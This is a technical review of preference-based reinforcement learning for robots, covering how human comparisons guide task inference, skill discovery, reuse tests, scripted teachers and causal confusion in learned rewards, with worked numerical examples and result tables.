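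A good question is one that people can answer confidently but on which the remaining candidate task vectors disagree. Suppose the task vector is either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, with equal probability. If two clips differ by $(2, 2)$, the same answer has probability 0.88 under both vectors, so the question is fairly easy but the answer gives no information about which vector is right. If the clips differ by $(2, -2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is 0.88 under one vector and 0.12 under the other. This question is just as easy, but its answer provides 0.47 bits of information about which vector is right.

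Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, use a related idea to choose behaviour instead of questions. Their method, OpTI-BFM, tries a task vector, sees the reward at each step and updates its estimate $\hat z$ of the true task by least squares. It selects the next vector to try by maximising

$$\psi(s,z) \cdot \hat z + \beta \sqrt{\psi(s,z)^\top V^{-1} \psi(s,z)}$$

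where $\psi(s,z)$ are the features that policy $\pi_z$ is expected to collect, $V$ records which features the agent has already seen, and $\beta$ sets how much uncertainty counts. The expression is the highest return that is still plausible. If one vector promises $5 \pm 1$ and another $4 \pm 3$, the agent tries the second, because it might be worth 7. If the trial narrows the estimate to $4 \pm 0.5$, the agent returns to the first.

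On the Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped tasks, OpTI-BFM needed only five episodes, or about 5,000 steps, to match a policy chosen with 50,000 labelled states. Needing a tenth as many labels helps when a program can compute the rewards, but no person would score 5,000 steps one by one. An algorithm could use logistic regression to estimate the same kind of uncertainty from comparisons, and use that estimate to choose clips. Rupf and colleagues did not try this. A comparison carries much less information than a numerical reward, so we can't infer from their result how many comparisons a person would have to make.

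### Letting the user pick a point

If a space is simple enough, people may not need to answer questions. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) uses human demonstrations to learn a space of styles with few enough dimensions to show on a screen. The user clicks on a point to choose a style, such as defensive or aggressive driving. The same point applies to several tasks, so a car set to drive defensively does so when it slows down, overtakes and joins a motorway. In user studies, people preferred this to indirect methods, particularly once they were familiar with it.

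Clicking lets a user correct the robot immediately, whereas a search with comparisons may need many answers before the behaviour changes. But clicking works only if neighbouring points produce similar behaviour and the user can learn what the directions mean. A forward-backward space with 50 or 100 unnamed coordinates is much too large to display this way. An interface could show a two-dimensional slice, but if the task the user wants lies outside it, the user would still need comparisons to find that task.

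## Using comparisons to choose which skills an agent practises

Searching a space for a task vector can only find behaviour that the agent has already learned. If a robot spent its training rolling on the floor, comparisons are unlikely to lead to a vector for careful walking. People's comparisons can also influence what the agent practises while it is still learning.

### How an agent learns skills without a reward

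In *unsupervised skill discovery*, the agent trains a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ without any reward from outside. Each vector $z$ is a *skill*, and different skills should produce behaviour that an observer can tell apart. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, taught simulated robots to walk and jump in this way. The usual objective is the mutual information between states and skills,

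$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about which skill is running and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing a state. In practice, a network $q(z \mid s)$ guesses the skill from the state, and the agent's reward is

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill in training. With four equally likely skills, a state that gives the skill away completely earns $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and a state that reveals nothing earns 0.

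This reward doesn't require the skills to be useful. A robot can earn the full 1.39 at nearly every step by holding its gripper still at four slightly different heights, which is as much as it could earn by opening the door, shutting it, slamming it and tearing off the handle.

Newer methods discourage standing still by rewarding distance. An encoder $\phi$ maps states to a space in which no two states lie further apart than some chosen distance between them allows, and the reward is

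$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s)) \cdot z$$

Over a whole run these rewards add up to $(\phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \phi(s_{\text{start}})) \cdot z$, so the agent must travel far in the direction of $z$, by any route. If a pit lies in the way and time is short, crossing it may earn more than going around it. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) describes a simulated cheetah that learned to roll in every direction, and *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) reports robots that trip or enter hazardous areas. To guide the agent, the first paper uses scores from foundation models and the second uses a few instruction videos. Comparisons can also guide the agent, and they can be used at several points.

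### Filtering recordings

*Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extracts skills from existing recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. An expert policy produced 601 recordings and a random policy produced another 601. A variational autoencoder compresses each stretch of ten actions into a vector $z$, and its decoder can reproduce the actions from $z$. Without guidance, half of the autoencoder's training would be on random movement.

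To prevent this, a scripted teacher marks 120 recordings as good or noisy. A classifier trained on these marks estimates how likely each recording is to be good, and the autoencoder weights each recording by that estimate. If the classifier gives expert recordings 0.95 and random ones 0.05, random movement makes up 5 percent of the training weight instead of 50.

Despite the paper's title, this stage uses judgements of single recordings rather than comparisons. The teacher makes comparisons later, when the robot learns a particular task by choosing among its skills. Each comparison is between clips of five skills (50 actions), and most tasks need 300 to 1,000 answers.

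On five of six tasks, such as opening a microwave and then moving a kettle, the method eventually matched one that had clean expert recordings and the true reward. Without the 120 marks, it solved none. However, telling an expert from a random policy is among the easiest judgements of this kind. The researchers also measured only task success, not skill diversity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter removes useful variety along with the noise.

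### Restricting skills to preferred states

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, use comparisons while the agent explores. Their method, CDP, fits an ordinary reward model to the answers and rescales its output to between 0 and 1. The *preferred region* contains every visited state whose predicted reward is at least a threshold $\beta$. A second network divides this region among the skills, and each skill earns reward for reaching its own part. The agent explores with these skills, clips of the new behaviour are used in the next comparisons, and CDP updates the region.

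The first test used a square room with a goal in the top right corner. The researchers gave CDP the true reward and a complete set of states, so this tested only the idea of using a region to guide skills. The skills all headed for the corner, while unguided skills spread evenly over the room. In a more realistic test, the agent explored for itself and learned the reward from a scripted teacher. It collected more true reward than agents using two other exploration methods, one of which used the same kind of learned reward. The researchers don't state how many comparisons the teacher made.

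The researchers also tried a simulated cheetah whose teacher preferred it to run backwards. When they distinguished skills by the raw state, a list of joint positions and velocities, the cheetah learned skills irrelevant to running. They then used the last hidden layer of the reward model instead, and the cheetah learned to run backwards at various speeds, much as it did when they specified velocity by hand. The comparisons therefore helped determine which differences counted as variety, though such a layer may drop whatever the teacher ignored.

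Comparisons of similarity serve a related purpose in quality diversity through human feedback, and weakly-supervised control lets users choose named factors for practice goals.

### Judging the whole movement

CDP judges where a skill goes but not how it gets there. A robot could deliver a glass of water to the right table while carrying it on its back. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, therefore add a learned preference reward $\hat r$ at every step:

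$$r = \alpha\, \hat r(s,a) + (\phi(s') - \phi(s)) \cdot z$$

The method, HaSD, starts with $\alpha = 0$ because early clips show too little coherent behaviour to be worth comparing. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ then rises to 0.2.

The simplest environment is a round room with four hazards. A scripted teacher makes 1,280 comparisons in ten rounds and prefers paths that go far from the start while avoiding the hazards. *Coverage*, the number of small squares that the skills visit, measures diversity, and the average true reward measures alignment. HaSD kept most of the coverage of unguided skills and had much better alignment. CDP found safe destinations but sometimes crossed hazards to reach them.

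In another test, a controller learned to reach random goals by choosing one of the skills at each step. It received reward only at the goal and had no information about the hazards.

| Source of the skills | Goals reached, percent | Cost from hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reward only | 99.5 | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5 | 6.7 |
| Preference reward first, then diversity | 68.9 | 3.9 |
| True reward first, then diversity | 75.6 | 9.5 |

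HaSD reduced the cost by 44 percent while reaching almost as many goals. The last two rows show an older method, SMERL, which maximises a reward before it increases variety. Its skills covered less of the room, which may explain why the controller missed so many goals.

These tests favour HaSD because the teacher prefers travelling far, which also encourages coverage. The teacher's preference and coverage conflict only around the hazards. When the teacher preferred the north-east instead, the skills covered only that part of the room.

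The researchers also tested five simulated robots in two larger rooms, with 2,800 comparisons for each run. In the room with hazards, the point robot and the racecar gave results like those above. The distance reward failed to teach the car, the dog-like robot and the ant to move around, so their unguided skills had low hazard costs because the robots hardly went anywhere. In the other room, where the teacher preferred clips in which a box moved far, all five robots pushed the box over a larger area with HaSD than without it.

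The only human answers came from the authors, who made 1,400 comparisons in an hour and trained a reward model on them. That model then supplied the answers during training, and the results were similar to those with the true reward. The authors could compare so quickly, in under three seconds each time, because a drawing of the path showed everything that mattered. A drawing of the path would not be enough to judge a robot carrying a glass.

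### Too much preference or too little

A small example shows how the weight $\alpha$ changes the direction each skill takes. A robot has four skills, one for each compass direction, and ends every run one unit from where it started. A skill earns 1 for going in its own direction, 0 for going sideways and $-1$ for going in the opposite direction. The preference reward for the run is 1 in the east, 0.5 in the north or west, and $-2$ in the south, where there is a pit. The southern skill earns $1 - 2\alpha$ by going south and $\alpha$ by going east, so it turns east once $\alpha$ exceeds one third. The northern skill turns east when $\alpha$ exceeds 2, and the western skill when it exceeds 4.

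| Weight $\alpha$ | Directions covered | Average preference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.875 |
| Above 4 | 1 | 1 |

The first increase removes the pit but also eliminates one direction. Going from there to the bottom row raises preference by only 0.25 and leaves four copies of the same behaviour.

HaSD's measurements follow the same pattern. With $\alpha = 0$, coverage was high and alignment low, and coverage shrank as $\alpha$ rose. In CDP, where the threshold $\beta$ has a similar role, the variance of the cheetah's speed across skills was highest at $\beta = 0.5$ and low at both extremes. At low thresholds the cheetah covered only short distances, and at high ones it ran fast under nearly every skill. Diversity is low in both cases, so a measure of it alone can't distinguish the two failures, but the average distance shows which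 one has occurred.

Distinguishability would be an even worse measure, because a network could perfectly tell apart four skills that all run east at slightly different speeds, even though those skills have collapsed for any practical purpose.

Skills can be poorly aligned because the reward model was trained on too few comparisons or because its weight, $\alpha$, is too low. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD's alignment fell to about the level of unguided skills. Raising $\alpha$ would not fix a shortage of comparisons, because the agent would follow a bad reward more closely. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons would show which problem is present.

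The right weight is also hard to transfer between projects because it depends on the scale of the learned reward, which comparisons barely constrain. Hussonnois and colleagues avoid choosing a weight in advance by training one policy that takes both $\alpha$ and $z$ as inputs. The user can then adjust the balance after training without making more comparisons. The policy worked for weights between those used in training but failed outside that range.

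*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the distance reward by a guidance weight instead of adding a preference reward to it. People label short segments good, neutral or bad. Each state gets a weight between 0 and 2, depending on how close it is to labelled states in the encoder's space. In the compass example, suppose the weight is 2 in the east and 0.1 in the south. If the encoder stays fixed, the southern skill earns 0.1 by going south and nothing by going east, so it still goes south. Multiplying therefore protects variety better than adding, but it only reduces the reward for entering the pit to near zero, without adding a penalty.

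Even with a well-chosen weight, the agent may learn only a few kinds of skill. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) argue in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* that preferences can lead to many ways of running forward and no way of kicking a ball. They ask people to name the kind of behaviour in each clip, or to mark it irrelevant, and reserve an equal share of the skills for each relevant kind. They prove that a comparison's chance of being informative about a relevant kind falls in proportion to $1/|\mathcal{C}|$ as the number of kinds $|\mathcal{C}|$ grows, while a label's chance does not fall. The proof assumes that people judge the clips in each comparison by one kind, selected beforehand. Unlike comparisons, labels also require people to know the kinds by name.

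### Guiding exploration but not the policy

In all these methods, mistaken answers affect what the agent learns to do. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid this with human-guided exploration (HuGE). The user supplies a goal, such as a kitchen with the microwave open, and people say which of two states is closer to it. Training then repeats four steps.

1. **Estimate distances.** A network learns a distance $d(s,g)$ from state $s$ to goal $g$, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
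2. **Choose a starting point.** The agent picks a state it has already visited, with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha d(s,g)}$. Here $\alpha$ sets how much the agent relies on the estimates.
3. **Explore.** The policy returns to that state, and the agent then acts at random to find new ones.
4. **Learn from what happened.** If the agent went from $s$ to $s'$, its actions become examples of how to reach $s'$ from $s$. The policy learns to imitate them, whatever people said about either state.

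Suppose three visited states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent starts from them in 67, 24 and 9 percent of runs. If the human answers were wrong and the third state is really the closest, the agent still starts from it in one run out of eleven. Progress continues, but about seven times more slowly than if the first and third estimates were swapped. A policy that maximised a reward based on the same estimates would go to the first state and stay there. A larger $\alpha$ weakens this protection. With $\alpha = 5$, the agent would start from the third state only about once in 22,000 runs.

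The researchers tested the mechanism directly in a four-room maze by adding noise to the distances a scripted teacher used to compare states. The agent needed more steps as the noise grew but still reached the goal. The largest noise level they showed was 1, in a maze where the start and goal are about 1.6 apart. If 1 is the standard deviation of the noise and the errors in the two distances are independent, the teacher would wrongly compare states in neighbouring rooms about 36% of the time.

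This shows that HuGE tolerates errors, but not that it tolerates them better than an agent trained on a learned reward, because the researchers didn't train such an agent with the same noise. Instead, they plot the noisy distance estimates, which have several peaks, and argue that a reward-based agent could get stuck at one of them.

Their main experiments compare the two approaches with scripted answers and no added noise. The table gives the average final distance from the goal on four of the six tasks, with a different scale for each task.

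| Task | HuGE | Reward learned from comparisons | True distance-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

In the two mazes, an agent with the true reward got close to the goal and one with a learned reward did not, so errors in the learned reward probably caused the failure. In block stacking, even an agent with the true reward failed, so HuGE's success there must come from how it explores and learns, not from its tolerance of mistaken answers.

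HuGE also has better evidence from people than the skill-discovery methods. For the kitchen task, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers (the recommended number was 30 each), and the agent learned faster than with scripted answers. A real robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 answers, and in another experiment it learned to draw a letter with 150. Both experiments also used five demonstrations. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) extends the approach to robots that must return to the starting position by themselves.

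Imitation in hindsight casts doubt on Torne and colleagues' claim that the policy converges to the best one even with poor answers. If the robot bumps into a table on its way to the microwave, the bump becomes part of an example of how to get there. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) found that learning action values from relabelled goals worked better than imitation, and recommends imitation only as a supplement.

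HuGE can keep human errors out of the policy because the agent can check for itself whether it has reached a goal state. It can't check whether a path was safe or a movement was polite. If people want skills with those qualities, their answers have to influence the policy, so errors in those answers will affect it too.

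## Testing whether the learned space can be reused

When a robot learns a new task using a shared space, the space may have contributed nothing. The task may have been easy, the new answers may have retrained the encoder, or the unlabelled recordings may have been enough. A test of reuse has to rule out each explanation. It also has to show that the space saves more human answers on new tasks than it took to build.

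### A test in five steps

We want to know whether a space learned from comparisons about, for example, doors, drawers and blocks helps with tasks that those comparisons didn't cover.

1. **Hold out whole tasks.** Researchers should set several tasks aside before training and keep their answers out of the encoder and out of any choice of settings. If they split the answers at random instead, every task lands on both sides of the split, and a good score may only mean that the encoder fits familiar tasks. The held-out set should include opposites, such as opening and shutting the same drawer, because a robot with one fixed habit can succeed at one of them. It also needs more than one or two tasks, since a thousand test answers about one task are still evidence about one task.
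2. **Freeze the encoder.** The new answers may change only the task vector or the weights. Otherwise they can rebuild the space, and the test measures ordinary learning. FB-PbRL's gains from fine-tuning, for instance, don't count as reuse.
3. **Vary the number of new answers, starting from zero.** A robot that succeeds with none gets its goal from somewhere else, such as the scene or its habits. Reversing all the answers is another cheap check, because a robot that still opens the drawer isn't using them.
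4. **Train a reward model from scratch on the same new answers.** It should have the same recordings and the same algorithm for training the policy. If it does as well as the shared space with 50 answers, the task was easy and the source answers saved nothing.
5. **Learn a second space from the same recordings without human labels.** A VAE or a forward-backward model would do, with as many dimensions as the first space. If both spaces need equally many new answers, the benefit came from the recordings. An encoder with random weights is a weaker version of this control but still worth including, since it beat some trained encoders in the tests of SIRL.

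Tests of reuse should measure how well the trained robot behaves. Accuracy on new comparisons is quicker to measure, but experiments described below show that a reward model can predict 97 percent of comparisons correctly and still train a robot that often fails.

### The labelling account

Suppose the space costs $N$ answers to build, a new task costs $n$ answers within it, and the same task costs $m$ answers without it. For $k$ new tasks, the space saves answers if

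$$N + kn < km, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad k > \frac{N}{m-n}$$

With the illustrative values $N = 2{,}000$, $m = 500$ and $n = 100$, learning and reusing the space takes fewer answers than separate training when there are more than five tasks. Both approaches need 2,500 answers for five tasks, while for six the shared space needs 2,600 and separate training needs 3,000.

The curves from the third and fourth steps give $n$ and $m$, which must be measured at the same level of performance. If the target is 80 percent success and the frozen space never exceeds 70 percent, $n$ has no value and there is no break-even point. The break-even point is also sensitive to $n$. If a new task takes 400 answers within the space instead of 100, it moves from five tasks to 20.

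The space learned without human labels is usually the harder baseline to beat. If it needs 150 answers per task, the human-labelled space saves only 50 answers per task and needs more than 40 tasks to make up for the 2,000 answers used to learn it. PrefO2O uses about 300 source answers and none on the target task, so it would need fewer answers in total on its first task if training from scratch took more than 300.

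Answers also differ in the time they take. If each source question takes ten seconds, because people watch three clips, and each new question takes five, people spend 20,000 seconds answering questions to learn the space and save 2,000 seconds per task. It then takes ten tasks instead of five to recover the time spent.

### Scripted teachers and the errors they imitate

A full test needs many thousands of answers, so researchers usually get most of them from a scripted teacher. The simplest one always picks the clip with the higher true return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made this teacher less perfect in five ways, changing one thing at a time:

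| Teacher | Human behaviour it imitates | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Judging close pairs unreliably | Choose with the Bradley-Terry probability |
| Mistake | Careless slips | Reverse 10 percent of answers at random |
| Skip | Refusing to judge two bad clips | Give no answer if both returns are below a threshold |
| Equal | Seeing no real difference | Answer "equal" if the returns are close |
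| Myopic | Remembering mostly the end of a clip | Multiply each reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it |

For example, suppose one ten-step clip shows a door open for the first six steps and another shows it open for the last five. The perfect teacher picks the first clip because its return is 6, compared with 5 for the second. The myopic teacher's weighted sums are about 3.1 and 4.1, so it picks the second.

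Lee and colleagues tested these teachers with PEBBLE and a version of the standard method on two walking and two manipulation tasks. Both methods often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers, which give wrong answers. The skip and equal teachers, which admit when they don't know, didn't cause this problem, and on the four-legged robot they led to better results than the perfect teacher.

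Real mistakes are less random than those simulated by reversing one answer in ten. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reversed 10 to 40 percent of a scripted teacher's answers but made the errors depend on what the clips contained. In one version, errors were more likely when two clips were similar, and in another, they fell on the pairs the reward model was least certain about. RIME, a method that filters out random errors, did much worse with some of these errors than with random ones, and in most settings methods with no filter did better than RIME.

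The loss function suggests why such errors are hard to catch. If the reward model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, reversing that answer raises its loss from 0.02 to 3.9, which a filter can easily spot. If the probability is 0.52, reversing the answer raises the loss only from 0.65 to 0.73. But some patterned errors are easier to filter than random ones, including errors on Walker that depended on how hard the robot's motors were working.

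All these teachers start from one true reward, so none of them penalises a clumsy movement that the reward ignores. Tests of a shared space also need teachers with different preferences. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes scripted users who weigh three properties of a trajectory differently, with noise that changes 16 or 28 percent of their answers. Noise also affects the space itself, as the tests with reversed factor rankings showed.

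### How human answers differ

Estimates of how often people and scripted teachers disagree vary widely. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5 to 10 percent in Atari games. Similar error rates in a scripted teacher made little difference in most games but hurt performance considerably in Montezuma's Revenge.

At the other extreme, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, had a person compare 1,000 pairs of simulated drone flights. Leaving out ties, the person's choices matched the hand-written reward only 60.7 percent of the time, although the same person had designed it. Merk and colleagues say this is because the reward can't express qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but there was only one annotator, and they report no repeated questions that would show how consistent the answers were. They also chose some pairs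 because their reward models disagreed about them, which probably made those pairs harder than average. The answers were still useful. Drones trained on human answers and drones trained on scripted ones both flew continuous loops in the real world, and another drone learned a vertical figure of eight from human answers alone.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, tested whether human answers train worse robots than scripted ones. They paid about 100 people with no background in robotics to compare clips. On nine walking datasets, one algorithm for training the policy (IQL) scored about 73 with human answers and 74 with scripted ones. Another (TD3BC) scored 52 with human answers and 75 with scripted ones. But when a transformer replaced the simple reward network, TD3BC scored 72 with human answers and 63 with scripted ones. Whether human answers give worse results therefore depends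 on the policy algorithm and the reward network.

In some tasks, human answers worked better than scripted ones. In simulated driving, the crowd's answers led to 71 percent success on average, compared with 63 percent for scripted answers, and most of the gain came in left turns. In the Atari game Breakout, the score was 33.5 with the crowd's answers and 3.0 with scripted ones, although the scores were nearly equal in three of the other four games. The researchers managed the crowds carefully, showing workers five examples annotated by experts and discarding labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on questions with known answers. In a trial on the left-turn task, these measures raised agreement with experts to 98 percent.

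In a newer comparison, the method of *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* averaged 78.6 over seven datasets with scripted answers and 75.5 with human ones. The largest drop was from 108.1 to 90.8, on a walking dataset. The results for the four manipulation tasks hardly changed, but the paper gives the same scripted result for two of them, so one may be a copying error.

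Scripted answers can also distort comparisons between methods. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 100 to 1,000 answers per dataset from its own researchers and found that they often disagreed with a scripted teacher, which missed things such as which way a robot in a maze was heading. With human answers on four walking datasets, an ordinary reward model averaged 62 and the paper's transformer averaged 84. The ordinary model did better with scripted answers, so a test with those alone would have understated its weakness. The opposite happened in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), where one of the competing methods did much worse with scripted answers than with human ones.

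Crowd answers pose a further problem for methods that assume a single annotator. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) warns that a crowd's answers may mix several kinds of preference that its algorithms do not capture well. Its main experiments use only scripted answers.

Training annotators can help, depending on what they learn. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people each compared 50 pairs of clips. Training them to judge by regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than no such training did, while training them to judge by return led to comparatively poor behaviour.

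A sensible compromise is to run all five steps of the test with a scripted teacher, then repeat the held-out tasks with human annotators at two or three points on the curve. The annotators should not be the researchers, and other people should judge the final behaviour, because the true reward may not describe what the annotators wanted.

### Causal confusion

Even perfect answers can produce a bad reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated tasks on 52,326 scripted comparisons each. The models predicted new comparisons from the same kind of data very well, yet the robots trained on them did badly:

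| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons, percent | Success with learned reward, percent | Success with true reward, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feed a person | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In the feeding task, the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so "closer to the mouth" and "further back" nearly always gave the same ranking. Suppose the learned reward is the negative of the spoon's position in front of the mouth, in centimetres. A spoon at 2 correctly gets a higher reward than one at 10, but a spoon 5 centimetres behind the mouth, at $-5$, gets a reward of 5, which is higher than the 0 for a spoon at the mouth.

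In the reaching task, speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings. The trained arm folded up and spun far faster than in the recordings. It scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while an arm that reached the target scored 3.4. The policy algorithm had therefore worked as intended, and the fault lay in the learned reward.

Tien and colleagues then looked for what makes such *causal confusion* worse. Removing inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. Errors in the answers made behaviour much worse, while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. In the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. An agent given the true reward and the same restricted view still succeeded 99 percent of the time.

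*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates reward confusion to a problem in the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and agents learned to run right instead of fetching it. The problem is more serious in a shared space, because a frozen encoder carries the same confusion into every later task. The test needs scenes that break the usual correlation, as well as comparisons between clips of the newly trained robot, because held-out comparisons from the same recordings won't reveal the confusion.

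### Asking people for their reasons

People could also say why they preferred a clip. Suppose a person prefers a robot that picks up a large red cube to one that picks up a small blue cube. This preference fits both "larger is better" and "red is better". If the person adds "because the cube is larger", an algorithm that can use the sentence can identify size as the reason.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, propose a way to do this called ReCouPLe. A language model, which stays frozen, turns the task's description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. A trainable encoder turns the clip into a vector $\phi$, and the clip's reward is $\phi \cdot \theta$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it, which also splits the reward:

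$$\phi \cdot \theta = \frac{(\phi \cdot \psi)(\psi \cdot \theta)}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2} + r_\perp$$

The first term is the reward that the reason explains, and $r_\perp$ is the rest. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the first term alone, so the reason has to account for the person's choice. In the stricter version, a second loss penalises any difference in $r_\perp$ between the two clips. The looser version only encourages the clips to differ more in the first term than in $r_\perp$. In both versions, a third loss stops the first term from making up the whole reward.

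For example, let $\psi = (1, 0)$ stand for size and $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$ for the task. The preferred clip is at $(2, 1)$ and the rejected one at $(1, 3)$. Their total rewards are 2.2 and 2.6, so the model ranks them wrongly. Size, the reason, accounts for 1.6 of the preferred clip's total and 0.8 of the rejected clip's, which is the right order. This leaves remainders of 0.6 and 1.8. The strict version penalises the squared difference between these remainders, $(0.6 - 1.8)^2 = 1.44$, which pushes the encoder to stop using other differences between the clips, such as colour.

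Both vectors in the factor $\psi \cdot \theta$ come from the frozen language model, so that model alone determines how much a given reason can count in a given task. If the two vectors are at right angles, the reason can't explain any preference.

For a new task, the reward model needs only a description. Hwang and colleagues tested this after training on 6,000 comparisons from three manipulation tasks: pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and picking and placing it past a wall. The held-out task was to pick and place an object with no wall. In separate tests with cubes, the larger cube always had the same colour during training on a task, and the colours were swapped afterwards. The table gives the accuracy of predicted preferences, in percent, for a reward model shared across tasks and for the strict version of ReCouPLe:

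| Test | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube, two training tasks | 60.0 | 82.0 |
| The same, from camera images | 16.7 | 70.7 |
| Pull the larger cube, four training tasks | 90.7 | 86.0 |
| Held-out task with no wall | 54.7 | 66.3 |

The model without reasons had an accuracy of 16.7 percent, far below chance, which means that it was mostly following colour. Reasons helped in most of the tests, except pulling. On the held-out task, the method reached a modest 66.3 percent, but it reached only 65.0 percent on the most similar training task, so it seems to have lost little in the transfer. Hwang and colleagues report that policies trained with its rewards did up to twice as well on new tasks as those of competing methods.

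People don't need to explain every answer. With reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe's accuracy on the first test was 78.3 percent, compared with 54.0 percent for an ordinary reward model trained on that task alone. Doubling the comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task raised ReCouPLe's accuracy from 82.0 to 91.3 percent but barely helped the other methods. Their small gains make sense, because more pairs of large red and small blue cubes provide no new evidence about which property matters.

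All of this happened in simulation, and a program supplied both the answers and the reasons. In the held-out test, the program drew each reason from the parts of the true reward that separated the two clips. People may give vague reasons or invent reasons after choosing by instinct. The transfer test also did not include a reward model trained from scratch on the held-out task, so it gives $n = 0$ for the labelling account but no value for $m$.

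### Telling failures apart

When a robot fails on a held-out task, the first thing to check is whether people answer the comparisons consistently. Suppose they give the same answer to a repeated question 82 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, each answer is right about 90 percent of the time, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. No model can then predict more than about 90 percent of their answers. If the model predicts 88 percent, its errors are mostly due to noise in the answers, but at 70 percent there must be another cause as well.

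Unfreezing the encoder, for diagnosis only, helps researchers find out what is missing. If accuracy on held-out answers then rises sharply, the space lacks information that the observations contain. If it doesn't, the observations may lack that information too, as with the hidden food. Researchers can also skip the comparisons when they can specify the task directly, for instance with an image of the goal. If the robot still fails, the problem is in its policy or its recordings, and more answers won't fix it.

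| Failure | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Missing factor | People answer consistently, but the frozen space can't fit their answers | Check that the sensors record the factor, collect comparisons about it and retrain the encoder |
| Spurious factor | Accuracy collapses when colour, lighting or viewpoint changes, or predicted reward rises while behaviour gets worse | Record scenes that break the correlation, remove irrelevant inputs, ask for reasons, and compare clips of the trained robot |
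| Noisy labels | The same person answers repeated questions differently | Give examples, allow "equal" and "can't tell", and replace pairs that confuse people |
| Poor data coverage | The robot fails even with the right task vector, mostly in places the recordings rarely reach, such as the far room in FB-PbRL's maze | Record more behaviour there before asking for more comparisons |
| Task vector outside the trained region | The vector is far from those used in training, and moving it further changes nothing or makes behaviour erratic | Keep the search inside the trained region, or train the policy on a wider range of vectors |
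| Space specialised to one task | After fine-tuning, the new task goes well but stored vectors for old tasks work worse than before | Keep the original networks, fine-tune a copy, and include old task vectors in the fine-tuning |
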